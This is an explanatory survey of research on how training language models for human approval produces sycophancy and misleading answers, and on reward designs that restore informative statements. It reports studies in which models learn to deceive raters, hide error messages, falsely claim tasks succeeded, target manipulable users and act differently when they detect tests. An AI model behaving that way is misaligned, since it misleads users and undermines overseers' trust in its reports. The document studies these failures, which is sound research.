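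The raters' comments help explain what changed. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained one's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it could start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the model's wrong arguments were consistent and its invented statistics sounded authoritative. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read, so raters relied on their own simple tests, all of which its faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the rater, rather than the untrained model's, even though it passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 per cent.

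The model's verdicts were right about as often as before, so they were about as informative. Its arguments, however, became less informative. A muddled argument had been a sign of a wrong answer, but after training the model gave good arguments for wrong answers too. Economists would call this a move towards pooling, where the model argues the same way whether or not it is right.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and they misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than training itself. It is less clear how large the effects would be in today's far more capable models. A better model is wrong less often, but its mistakes may be harder to find.

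### Raters who see only part of the work

More time doesn't help raters if they never see the important facts. When a chatbot searches the web or runs commands on a computer, the user may see only the result. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what approval training rewards when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, the rater has some belief about the rest and prefers whichever piece of work has the higher expected value under that belief. The reward model therefore learns the rater's estimate of how good the work is, which can differ from its actual quality.

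One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages. Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 to the user, a failure the user knows about is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −5, because the user carries on with broken software. The rater assumes that a log without errors means success nine times in ten, and so values it at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. If half of all installations succeed, the averages are:

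| | True value | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that shows errors | 5 | 4.25 |
| Assistant that hides errors | 2.5 | 8.5 |

Training on these scores favours an assistant that hides errors. Every job then ends with a clean log, so a clean log carries no information about whether the software works. The assistant is babbling, even though the rater wants only working software and has no taste for flattery.

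Lang and colleagues proved that something of this kind must happen whenever the highest-scoring behaviour is not also the best. For any way of behaving,

average score − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose the behaviour with the highest score is worse than the best available. Its score is at least as high even though its true value is lower, so the rater must overestimate it more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a model looks better because the rater overestimates it more. They call it "overjustification" when a model does worse at the task in order to keep the rater from underestimating it. An assistant might fill the screen with needlessly detailed logs to prove that it did the work.

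Only deceptive inflation supports the view that approval training makes statements uninformative. Overjustification wastes effort, but it can leave the rater better informed. The theorem guarantees that at least one of the two will occur, but not which one or how large it will be. It applies only when the same events always look the same to the rater.

The result depends on the rater not knowing how the assistant behaves. According to Lang and colleagues, an ideal reasoner who did know would score every assistant at its true value. In the example, that rater would give the error-hiding assistant's clean logs 2.5 instead of 8.5, and training would favour honesty. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge has this kind of knowledge about the prosecutor, but Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume the same of raters, who see one piece of work at a time.

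### When users do the rating

Unlike professional raters, users have a stake in the answers they judge. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people think of a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel.

In one study, eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, responded to more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

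This puts a limit on how much such support can tell a user. Suppose half of the people who ask are in the right, and a model supports every one of them as well as 51 per cent of the others. Its support should then raise a user's confidence from 50 per cent to 66. If the model supports fewer of the people who are in the right, its support is worth less, and at 51 per cent it would be worth nothing. (A forum's verdict isn't the truth, of course, but it is the sort of outside opinion that someone asking this question wants.)

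Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The supportive chatbot made these participants feel about 25 per cent more in the right than the critical one did, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

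Participants nevertheless trusted the supportive model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher for quality, in both the imagined conflicts and the live chats. Neither a friendlier, more human tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to how far participants were swayed. This suggests that the reply's content persuaded them, and that changing a chatbot's tone wouldn't solve the problem.

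A 9 per cent difference in ratings is modest, and Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on those ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users to get good feedback. In a booking task, a model learned to claim that a booking had gone through when it hadn't. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users can hide a severe problem for a few of them. Simulated users may be easier to read than real ones, so the experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce manipulation and deception, but not how often it does.

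The best-known case involving real users is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI began removing three days after releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the usual pre-release tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model included none specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update.

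OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It fits what Cheng and colleagues found, since users in the trial liked the model. It also shows that the gap between approval and truth depends partly on the developer's choices. With much the same raters and users, the same company got a noticeably more sycophantic model by changing how much weight it gave each kind of approval.

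### Sycophancy before approval training

Some sycophancy arises before a model is trained for human approval. Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning and found that two kinds of sycophancy increased: biased feedback, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training on internet text and example answers must have contributed, perhaps because people who write to each other online often share views.

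Selecting answers for higher reward sometimes made them less sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes and agreed with their wrong suggestions less often. Later tests by Shapira and colleagues also had mixed results.

The sycophancy of a finished chatbot is a poor measure of how far approval departs from truth, because a model that agreed too readily before approval training may still do so afterwards, even if its raters did not favour agreement. Comparisons between true and false answers measure the gap more directly. They suggest a smaller gap on ordinary factual questions than the 98 per cent rate of wrongly admitted mistakes would imply.

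Approval training is still part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it during training, and this one didn't. A reward that scores truth and agreement equally leaves in place whatever habits the model already had. The user gets the same unreliable answer whether training creates those habits or fails to remove them, but the remedy is different.

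### What counts as sycophancy

The measurements also depend on how sycophancy is defined, which is disputed. In most earlier studies, a model counted as sycophantic if it agreed with a false claim the user had stated. Cheng and colleagues argue that this misses what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. Suppose a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user's stated belief, so a test of agreement would not count it as sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues would, because it is what the user hoped to hear.

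Cheng and colleagues' measure is narrower than their concept. It counts only explicit approval of what the user did, so it leaves out replies that offer practical help without questioning the plan. Their comparison with people also depends on the people chosen, who were professional advice columnists and the writers of popular Reddit answers. These writers may be blunter than a friend would be, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the sources probably reflect American norms. The experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed were divided over softened criticism and reassurance.

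Much of this dispute is irrelevant to someone who wants to learn something from a model, because tests of sycophancy usually measure how much an answer changes with the user's opinion rather than with the facts. A chatbot that told everyone their plan was hopeless would pass most of them, but users would learn nothing about their plans from it.

A milder form of this failure has started to appear in developers' reports. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but it also found slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Users gain information if the extra criticism goes to bad plans, but if the model criticises good and bad plans alike, the developer has replaced one slant with another. A falling sycophancy score doesn't show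 which of these has happened.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model achieved the best results of any model so far on Anthropic's broadest test, an automated audit of thousands of simulated conversations and tasks. The audit covers much besides sycophancy, including whether a model acts without permission, so a better overall result is only weak evidence that a model is less sycophantic.

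Models may also behave differently outside tests. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a figure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's examination of the model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that recognises a test of flattery might well flatter less during it. The trend since 2023 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

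### Where the gap is large enough to matter

Raters' taste for agreement seems to be fairly weak on average. Their ability to spot mistakes varies far more, and a simple calculation suggests that it matters more. Suppose raters who can't tell which answer is right choose the agreeable one 56 per cent of the time, in line with Sharma and colleagues' estimate, while raters who notice the mistake always choose the correction. If a share q of raters notice, the agreeable answer wins with probability

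0.56 × (1 − q)

The reward favours the correction once more than about 11 per cent of raters, or one in nine, notice the mistake. With a stronger preference for agreement, such as 73 per cent, nearly one in three would have to notice.

Most raters would clear the low bar of one in nine on well-known facts, so approval training should usually make a model more accurate on them. The results from Shapira and colleagues, and those from Sharma and colleagues on easier misconceptions, agree with this. The gap between approval and truth is also small where a developer can replace the rater with a proper check, such as a full set of tests for a program.

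Long documents and complicated code are less safe than the calculation suggests, because training rewards mistakes that raters miss and so lowers q, the share they notice. Wen and colleagues' raters noticed most faulty programs before the model was trained, but only about half afterwards. The false argument convinced some raters, which is worse than their failing to notice a mistake. A topic can therefore start on the safe side of the line and cross it as optimisation pressure increases.

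The gap is most likely to be large on questions where q starts close to zero, such as whether a business plan will work, who was to blame for an argument, or what an assistant did while nobody was watching. On these questions, even a slight preference for agreeable or impressive answers decides the reward, because accuracy barely affects it. Users rating answers about their own lives probably also prefer agreement more strongly than paid strangers do, so q would need to be higher on the same questions where it is lowest. Nobody has yet measured how much information the leading models' answers to these questions contain, partly because the true answers are so hard to establish.

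## Whether readers can undo the slant

A reader who knows that a model flatters can sometimes work out what a frank answer would have been. If the model adds two points to every business plan's rating out of ten, a reader who knows this can subtract them and lose no information. If it adds anything from zero to four points and the reader can't tell how many, a plan rated 7 could deserve anything from 3 to 7. The reader can still subtract the average exaggeration, but the rest acts like random error. If the model gives every plan a 9, good or bad, readers can't learn anything about a plan from its rating, however well they know the model.

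Even a known slant can cause some pooling. An adviser who adds two points to every score on a ten-point scale has to give a 10 to plans worth 8, 9 and 10, so a reader who knows about the added points still can't tell those plans apart by their scores.

### What an unknown slant costs

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, describe the unknown slant with a simple model. Two users want to estimate a number θ, perhaps the best share of their savings to put into stocks. One leans towards a high share and the other towards a low one. An AI has some evidence about θ, which is off by a random error ε, and it sends each user the message

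m = θ + ε + β × d

Here d is +1 for the user who leans up and −1 for the user who leans down, and β is the strength of the AI's sycophancy. Users know how strong sycophancy usually is and how much it varies, but not how strong it is in the answer they are reading.

The AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's model weighs a penalty for misreporting its evidence against a gain from slanting its message toward the user's view. Neither depends on how the user responds to the message, so the AI doesn't exaggerate more when users start to discount what it says. Crawford and Sobel's adviser does exaggerate more, which is why readers can't correct its message by subtracting the expected slant. A released chatbot is closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's AI because its weights don't change when readers become more sceptical. A later version trained on sceptical readers' ratings might behave differently.

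A rational user subtracts the average slant from the message and then averages the result with their own starting estimate. The right weight on the advice is

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance + slant variance)

The prior variance measures how unsure the user was to begin with. Set it to 1 and the error variance to 0.25.

| | Slant of known size | Slant variance of 0.75 | Complete pooling |
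|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the advice | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| User's remaining variance | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1.16 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average slant doesn't appear in the formula, so an adviser who exaggerates hugely but predictably does this user no harm. Erratic exaggeration does real harm, even if it is small on average.

Both users move towards the same evidence, so the advice should bring them closer together. If their starting estimates are 1 apart, they end up 0.2 apart on average when they know the slant, and 0.5 apart when the slant's variance is 0.75.

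This assumes sophisticated users, who know the average slant. Naive users underestimate it, subtract too little and stay too close to where they started. The gap between two such users changes by

w × (2 × amount by which they underestimate the slant − starting gap)

If each underestimates the slant by half the distance between them, the advice brings them no closer, whatever weight they give it. If they underestimate it by more than that, the advice moves them further apart. A naive user, who takes every message at face value, can also do worse than someone who never asked. With a weight of 0.8, the naive user's average squared error is 0.2 + 0.64β², where β is the slant. This exceeds their starting error of 1 once the slant passes about 1.1. A sophisticated user, who knows the slant, has an average squared error of 0.2 however large the slant is.

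In the model, users who don't know the slant can also remove it by asking the same question twice, once as someone leaning up and once as someone leaning down. The two answers are off by +β and −β, so their average contains no slant. This works only if the AI slants its answers equally toward both positions. It also fails under pooling, because an AI that endorses whatever it hears gives two answers that cancel out, and their average contains no information.

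### Slanted advice that reduced disagreement

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested what sycophantic advice does to real choices. They recruited 1,510 Americans online, sampled to match the adult population in gender, race and age. Each participant made 10 decisions from a set of 30. Seven had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill. Most of the others depended at least partly on preferences, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Most decisions could affect participants' pay. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from earlier research, so they couldn't pick decisions that suited a particular result.

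Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned either to decide immediately or to chat with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for up to four minutes. Some chatbots had an ordinary prompt, and others were instructed to help the participant feel confident about their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations relevant to the decisions and had another language model record which ones came up in each of about 10,000 conversations. They checked a sample of its records against human raters. The chatbot mentioned roughly 40 per cent of the considerations that supported the user's leaning and 26 per cent of those against it. It was also more agreeable than challenging, and more flattering than critical, on all 30 decisions.

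Its advice nevertheless brought people closer together. Without a chat, participants who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The estimates suggested convergence on 25 of the 30 decisions, though only ten of these effects were at least marginally significant. The only decision with comparable evidence of divergence was how much to pay for coffee. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that sycophantic advice would push people apart.

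Flattery had some effect on participants. The chatbot with the extra instructions raised supporting considerations 77 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the ordinary one, and the convergence almost disappeared. But this chatbot didn't drive people apart, and participants found it slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

The ordinary chatbot's slant doesn't seem to have been unusually weak. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including those used in the leading chat products of September 2026. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but about three-quarters did so less than the chatbots in the experiment.

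On decisions with correct answers, participants' errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, which is better evidence that they learned something than convergence alone. Advice that nudged everyone towards the middle would also produce convergence. However, convergence was stronger in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or gave more of the case against the user. Participants became more confident in their choices, but flattery could explain that.

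It is less clear whether participants corrected for the slant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that they did, because those who used AI at least weekly converged more, as experienced users should if they have learned to expect flattery. But weekly users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight. In the model, the average effect is consistent with both explanations. Users would converge by about 0.22 standard deviations if they corrected for the slant perfectly and gave the advice a weight of 0.21, or if they underestimated the slant by 0.3 and gave the advice a weight of 0.5. The experiment is good evidence that slanted advice can still inform people, but much weaker evidence that people correct for the slant.

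These findings are compatible with the effects Cheng and colleagues found in quarrels, because that experiment compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one, not with no chatbot. The subject may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may outweigh information in politics or personal conflict, where people are more personally invested.

### Whether a model's confidence survives

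Readers could correct for the slant more easily if a model's confidence still showed which answers to doubt. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident, and so on for other levels of confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

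Training on human preferences tends to increase this error. Models are usually well calibrated beforehand, but Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found errors of 14 to 20 per cent in several models trained this way. They attribute the problem to what they call preference collapse. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, preference training often pushes the model to favour that answer far more than 60 per cent of the time. The effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one option whether or not it is right.

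Xiao and colleagues reduced the calibration error to between 2 and 7 per cent with further training on questions with known answers. One version of their method groups the model's answers by confidence, measures how often the answers in each group are right, and trains the model's confidence towards that figure. According to their theory, this doesn't reduce accuracy up to a certain level of performance, but further gains beyond that level require some loss of calibration.

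The most direct test of whether sycophancy makes calibration even worse found almost no effect, despite being titled *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026). Sahoo rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for agreeing with wrong answers planted in its prompts, and added a bonus for confident language. On 1,000 exam questions, its calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a version trained on correct trivia answers. Differences of this size would arise by chance about four times in ten.

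The null result isn't very reassuring, because the training may have been too weak to matter. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited the effect.

Sahoo also tried to reduce all three models' calibration error without retraining them. A correction fitted on 200 questions with known answers cut the error on the other 800 by 40 to 64 per cent. The sycophantic model's remaining error was 0.042 and the trivia-trained model's was 0.037, a difference Sahoo interprets as lasting damage from sycophancy. But the original model's remaining error was 0.060, the highest of the three, so the comparison hardly supports that interpretation.

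Such repairs work because overconfidence is often a kind of slant. A model that claims 90 per cent confidence when it is right 80 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent when it is right 60 per cent of the time, is easy to correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that inflating every confidence by the same amount does not change the ranking of answers. If the model instead claimed 95 per cent confidence in every answer, no correction could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

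Most readers, however, don't know the size of the inflation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures, though OpenAI had published some for GPT-4. Xiao and colleagues and Sahoo also measured the probabilities a model assigns internally to answer options, whereas users see only its words. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities and poorly calibrated words, or the reverse.

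The repairs also need questions with known answers, such as exam questions. A correction fitted on these may not work for questions without known answers, such as those about untried business plans.

### Relying on an adviser of unknown alignment

A reader who doesn't know which way an adviser is slanted can't correct for the slant. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out how far to rely on such an adviser. In their theory, the adviser reports its evidence honestly with a known probability, α, and otherwise might say anything. They look for the rule that guarantees the reader the best result, assuming that a dishonest adviser does as much harm as it can.

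On a true-or-false question, the reader should ignore the adviser if α is one half or less. Suppose the odds are even and the adviser knows the answer. If it is honest half the time and lies the other half, "true" is right half the time, so hearing it doesn't change the odds. Lying hides the answer less effectively when a question has more possible answers, because the liar has to spread its lies among them. With ten equally likely answers and an adviser who is honest 20 per cent of the time, the answer it names is right 20 per cent of the time, twice as often as a guess. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold can be as low as one divided by the number of possible answers.

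Advisers often report a probability instead of a flat answer. Dworczak and Smolin find that the reader should then take moderate reports at face value and treat extreme ones as if they were less extreme. They give the example of a doctor who has some evidence from an interview with a patient and also gets an AI's estimate, from an X-ray, of the chance that the patient is ill. When missing an illness and ordering a needless test are equally bad, and every estimate is equally likely beforehand, their formula gives these ranges:

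| Chance that the AI is honest | Estimates the doctor should take at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the AI is honest 75 per cent of the time, the doctor should treat estimates of 70 per cent and 99 per cent alike, as 64 per cent. Distrust can therefore make the doctor ignore a real difference between the two estimates, even when the AI is honest.

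If the reader has only two options and no evidence of their own, the best policy is nearly always to follow the advice completely or ignore it. In the earlier business plan example, half the plans are sound, a sound plan gains $10,000, and the adviser knows which plans are sound. If a flawed plan loses $20,000, the reader should follow the adviser only when α is above two-thirds. If it loses just $2,000, the threshold rises to five-sixths, because going ahead with every plan already makes money on average.

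This caution is excessive for a model known to flatter. Such a model isn't adversarial, and its errors are mostly too favorable. A reader who discounted its extreme criticism as heavily as its extreme praise would throw away its most informative statements.

Comparing an adviser's claims with known averages can miss serious errors. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, imagine a treatment that helps 40 per cent of patients and harms the rest. A new test divides patients into a group of 40 per cent, all of whom would benefit, and a group of 60 per cent, all of whom would be harmed. A misaligned AI could report that the treatment helps two-thirds of the larger group and none of the smaller. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the known average and a check for overall slant would find none. A doctor who believed the report would treat only patients whom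 the treatment harms.

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in a revised version of the paper, look at limits on the AI instead. The person in charge fixes the share of patients the AI may treat and restricts how informative its data can be. In one example, the treatment helps four patients in nine, and each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1. An AI with unrestricted data that treats four-ninths of the patients would average 4/9 per patient at best and −4/9 at worst. Someone who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 would rather not use it. If the AI may treat only one patient in six, and its data are too coarse to pick out any group in which fewer than a third would benefit, the best case falls to 1/6 but the worst case improves to −1/18, and using the AI becomes worthwhile for the same person.

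Fudenberg and Liang also show that a cautious person should rely on the AI first for groups where the treatment works about half the time. When the treatment nearly always works or nearly always fails, treating everyone or no one already does well, so the AI offers less benefit relative to its risk.

Most chatbot users can't restrict a model's data in this way, but they can set themselves a quota. An investor with twelve plans might decide in advance to fund the two that the model rates highest. If the model adds two points to every rating and none reaches the top of the scale, the investor picks the same two plans as with honest ratings. A quota doesn't help if the model gives all twelve plans a 9, because the investor can't tell from the ratings which two are best.

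### Which loss the evidence shows

On everyday decisions, the evidence best fits a slant of uncertain size. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants got useful information from a chatbot that favoured their side, which rules out complete pooling, at least on the decisions with correct answers. But the slant varied from one decision to another, and in conversation it is rarely a number that a reader could subtract.

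Slants of known size occur mostly in artificial settings. The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* stated the truth plus their bias, but their prompts had specified that bias. Calibration repair is closer to a practical example, but it helps only people who have a few hundred checked answers, and most users have none.

Partial pooling is harder to rule out. Conlon and Schwardmann varied the user's leaning but kept the facts of each decision the same, so their experiment can't show how much the advice would have changed if the right answer had been different. The clearest signs of pooling come from training under strong optimisation pressure, as with Wei and colleagues' prosecutors. A direct test would give a chatbot good and bad versions of the same plan, each presented once by an enthusiastic user and once by a doubtful one. If the verdict depended only on the user's attitude, even a reader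 who knew this couldn't tell from the verdict whether the plan was good.

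## Whether changing the reward restores informative statements

If a model praises good and bad plans alike, readers can't adjust for the praise to work out which plans are good, so only changing the model can help. Shapira and colleagues would keep the approval reward but subtract a penalty for agreement. Other researchers want to change what earns the reward. A model might be rewarded for stating its confidence accurately, for giving advice that people still like once they know how it turned out, or for doing better than a competitor.

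### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Grading answers against a key removes the rater's preference for agreement from the reward, but the usual way of grading loses information in a different way. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Guessing therefore has a higher average score on every question, even a stranger's birthday, where a random date is right about once in 365 tries.

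If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly, a model that answers "I don't know" to those others scores 60. A model that guesses scores 70 and gives 30 wrong answers, on average. Users can rely on everything the first model asserts, but only 70 per cent of the second model's answers are right, and nothing in them shows which were guesses.

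The traditional fix is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 per cent. With a penalty of 1, the model that admits ignorance still scores 60, while the model that guesses drops to 40.

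Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few special tests for invented answers won't help much as long as developers choose models by their scores on the main tests.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), supports this argument with an experiment on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every factual question twice and declined to answer if the two attempts disagreed. Over 4,326 questions, this safeguard reduced all four models' errors, but it also reduced their correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The paper proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty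 is small and decline to answer when it is large.

### Paying for accurate confidence

A stated probability gives a reader more information than a choice between an answer and "I don't know". In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. The reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The squared terms are the Brier score, from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts.

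If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true one. The first term grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. A scoring rule that makes honest probabilities optimal is called proper.

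Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, connect such rewards to penalties for guessing by proving that averaging Kalai and colleagues' scoring over many thresholds gives a proper scoring rule. The reward above is the expected score in a quiz where the threshold is drawn at random, with low thresholds more common than high ones, and an answer counts only if the stated confidence exceeds the threshold. A model lowers its expected score if it overstates its confidence, because the quiz then counts answers that lose points on average, or if it understates it, because the quiz then leaves out answers that would gain points on average.

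If raters who like confident answers still contribute to the reward, adding λq to it, the stated confidence that maximizes the reward becomes p + λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the model would overstate every probability by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%. A reader who knew λ could subtract the excess, except when the model stated 100%.

The reward for correctness is essential because, under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, using only the Brier score as the reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions.

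Even with a reward for correctness, putting too much weight on the Brier score can lead a model to stop answering hard questions. Doubling that weight makes the expected reward for an honest answer p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by replying "Unknown" with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues had removed some of the documents needed to answer one set of questions. On that set, compared with training for correctness alone, doubling the weight lowered accuracy from 63 to 53 per cent on the easy questions and from 21 to 10 per cent on the hard ones. With the original weight, accuracy barely changed. Replying "Unknown" doesn't mislead anyone, but it withholds guesses that would sometimes have been right.

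Damani and colleagues compared their reward with ordinary right-or-wrong training on a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it once on questions that require combining facts from several documents and once on maths problems.

| Training and test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answers ranked above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, tested on similar questions | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% |
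| | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% |
| Documents, tested on six other sets | Right or wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| | With Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |
| Maths, tested on maths | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 47% |
| | With Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 67% |
| Maths, tested on five other sets | Right or wrong | 52.5% | 0.49 | 52% |
| | With Brier score | 50.9% | 0.25 | 60% |

The last column gives the chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50 per cent is equivalent to a coin toss. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was therefore almost useless for telling which answers to doubt. Using the Brier score in the reward made it informative with little or no loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the calibration error on the document questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, so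 most of the improvement came from the reward.

The benefit carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. The calibration error on these was still at least 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

The method doesn't always work, either. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on trivia questions with a similar reward. Over 437 training steps, average confidence stayed between 91 and 93 per cent, while accuracy was mostly between 69 and 81 per cent. The researchers hadn't tuned this training much. Confidence may also have stayed high because the model nearly always stated about 92 per cent, which left training few lower figures to reinforce. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, a very rare habit grows slowly for the same reason.

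Calibrated statements can still be uninformative. If half of all business plans succeed, a model that gives every plan a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help readers tell which plans are more likely to succeed. The Brier score penalises such forecasts. Their average loss is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a model that correctly sorts plans into those with an 80 per cent chance and those with a 20 per cent chance.

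But this reward requires someone to know which plans succeeded. A developer who doesn't know could use raters' verdicts instead, and the model would then learn to predict approval. Suppose raters would accept a true but awkward answer 70 per cent of the time and a polished falsehood 80 per cent of the time. The expected reward is the square of the chance of acceptance, so the falsehood earns 0.64 and the truth 0.49. The model would give the false answer and say that it was 80 per cent sure. This example is plausible, since Wen and colleagues' raters approved most of the trained model's wrong answers about long passages.

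### Rating advice after its consequences

Raters might judge advice better if they saw what happened to people who followed it. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones is unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate the consequences in *RLHS*. A language model plays the user, talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, and a simulation then produces the outcome. The evaluator, also a language model, sees the outcome before choosing the better of two conversations.

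When evaluators rate a conversation as soon as it ends, they have to predict how useful the advice will be. The chatbot's claims influence that prediction, so the chatbot can raise its rating by raising their expectations. The simulation prevents this if it generates outcomes without using what the chatbot said.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the user had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked a feature the user required, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored 1 if it was the cheapest suitable product, and proportionally less if it cost more.

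Training on immediate ratings made simulated users more satisfied and their purchases worse. In one case, a user needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

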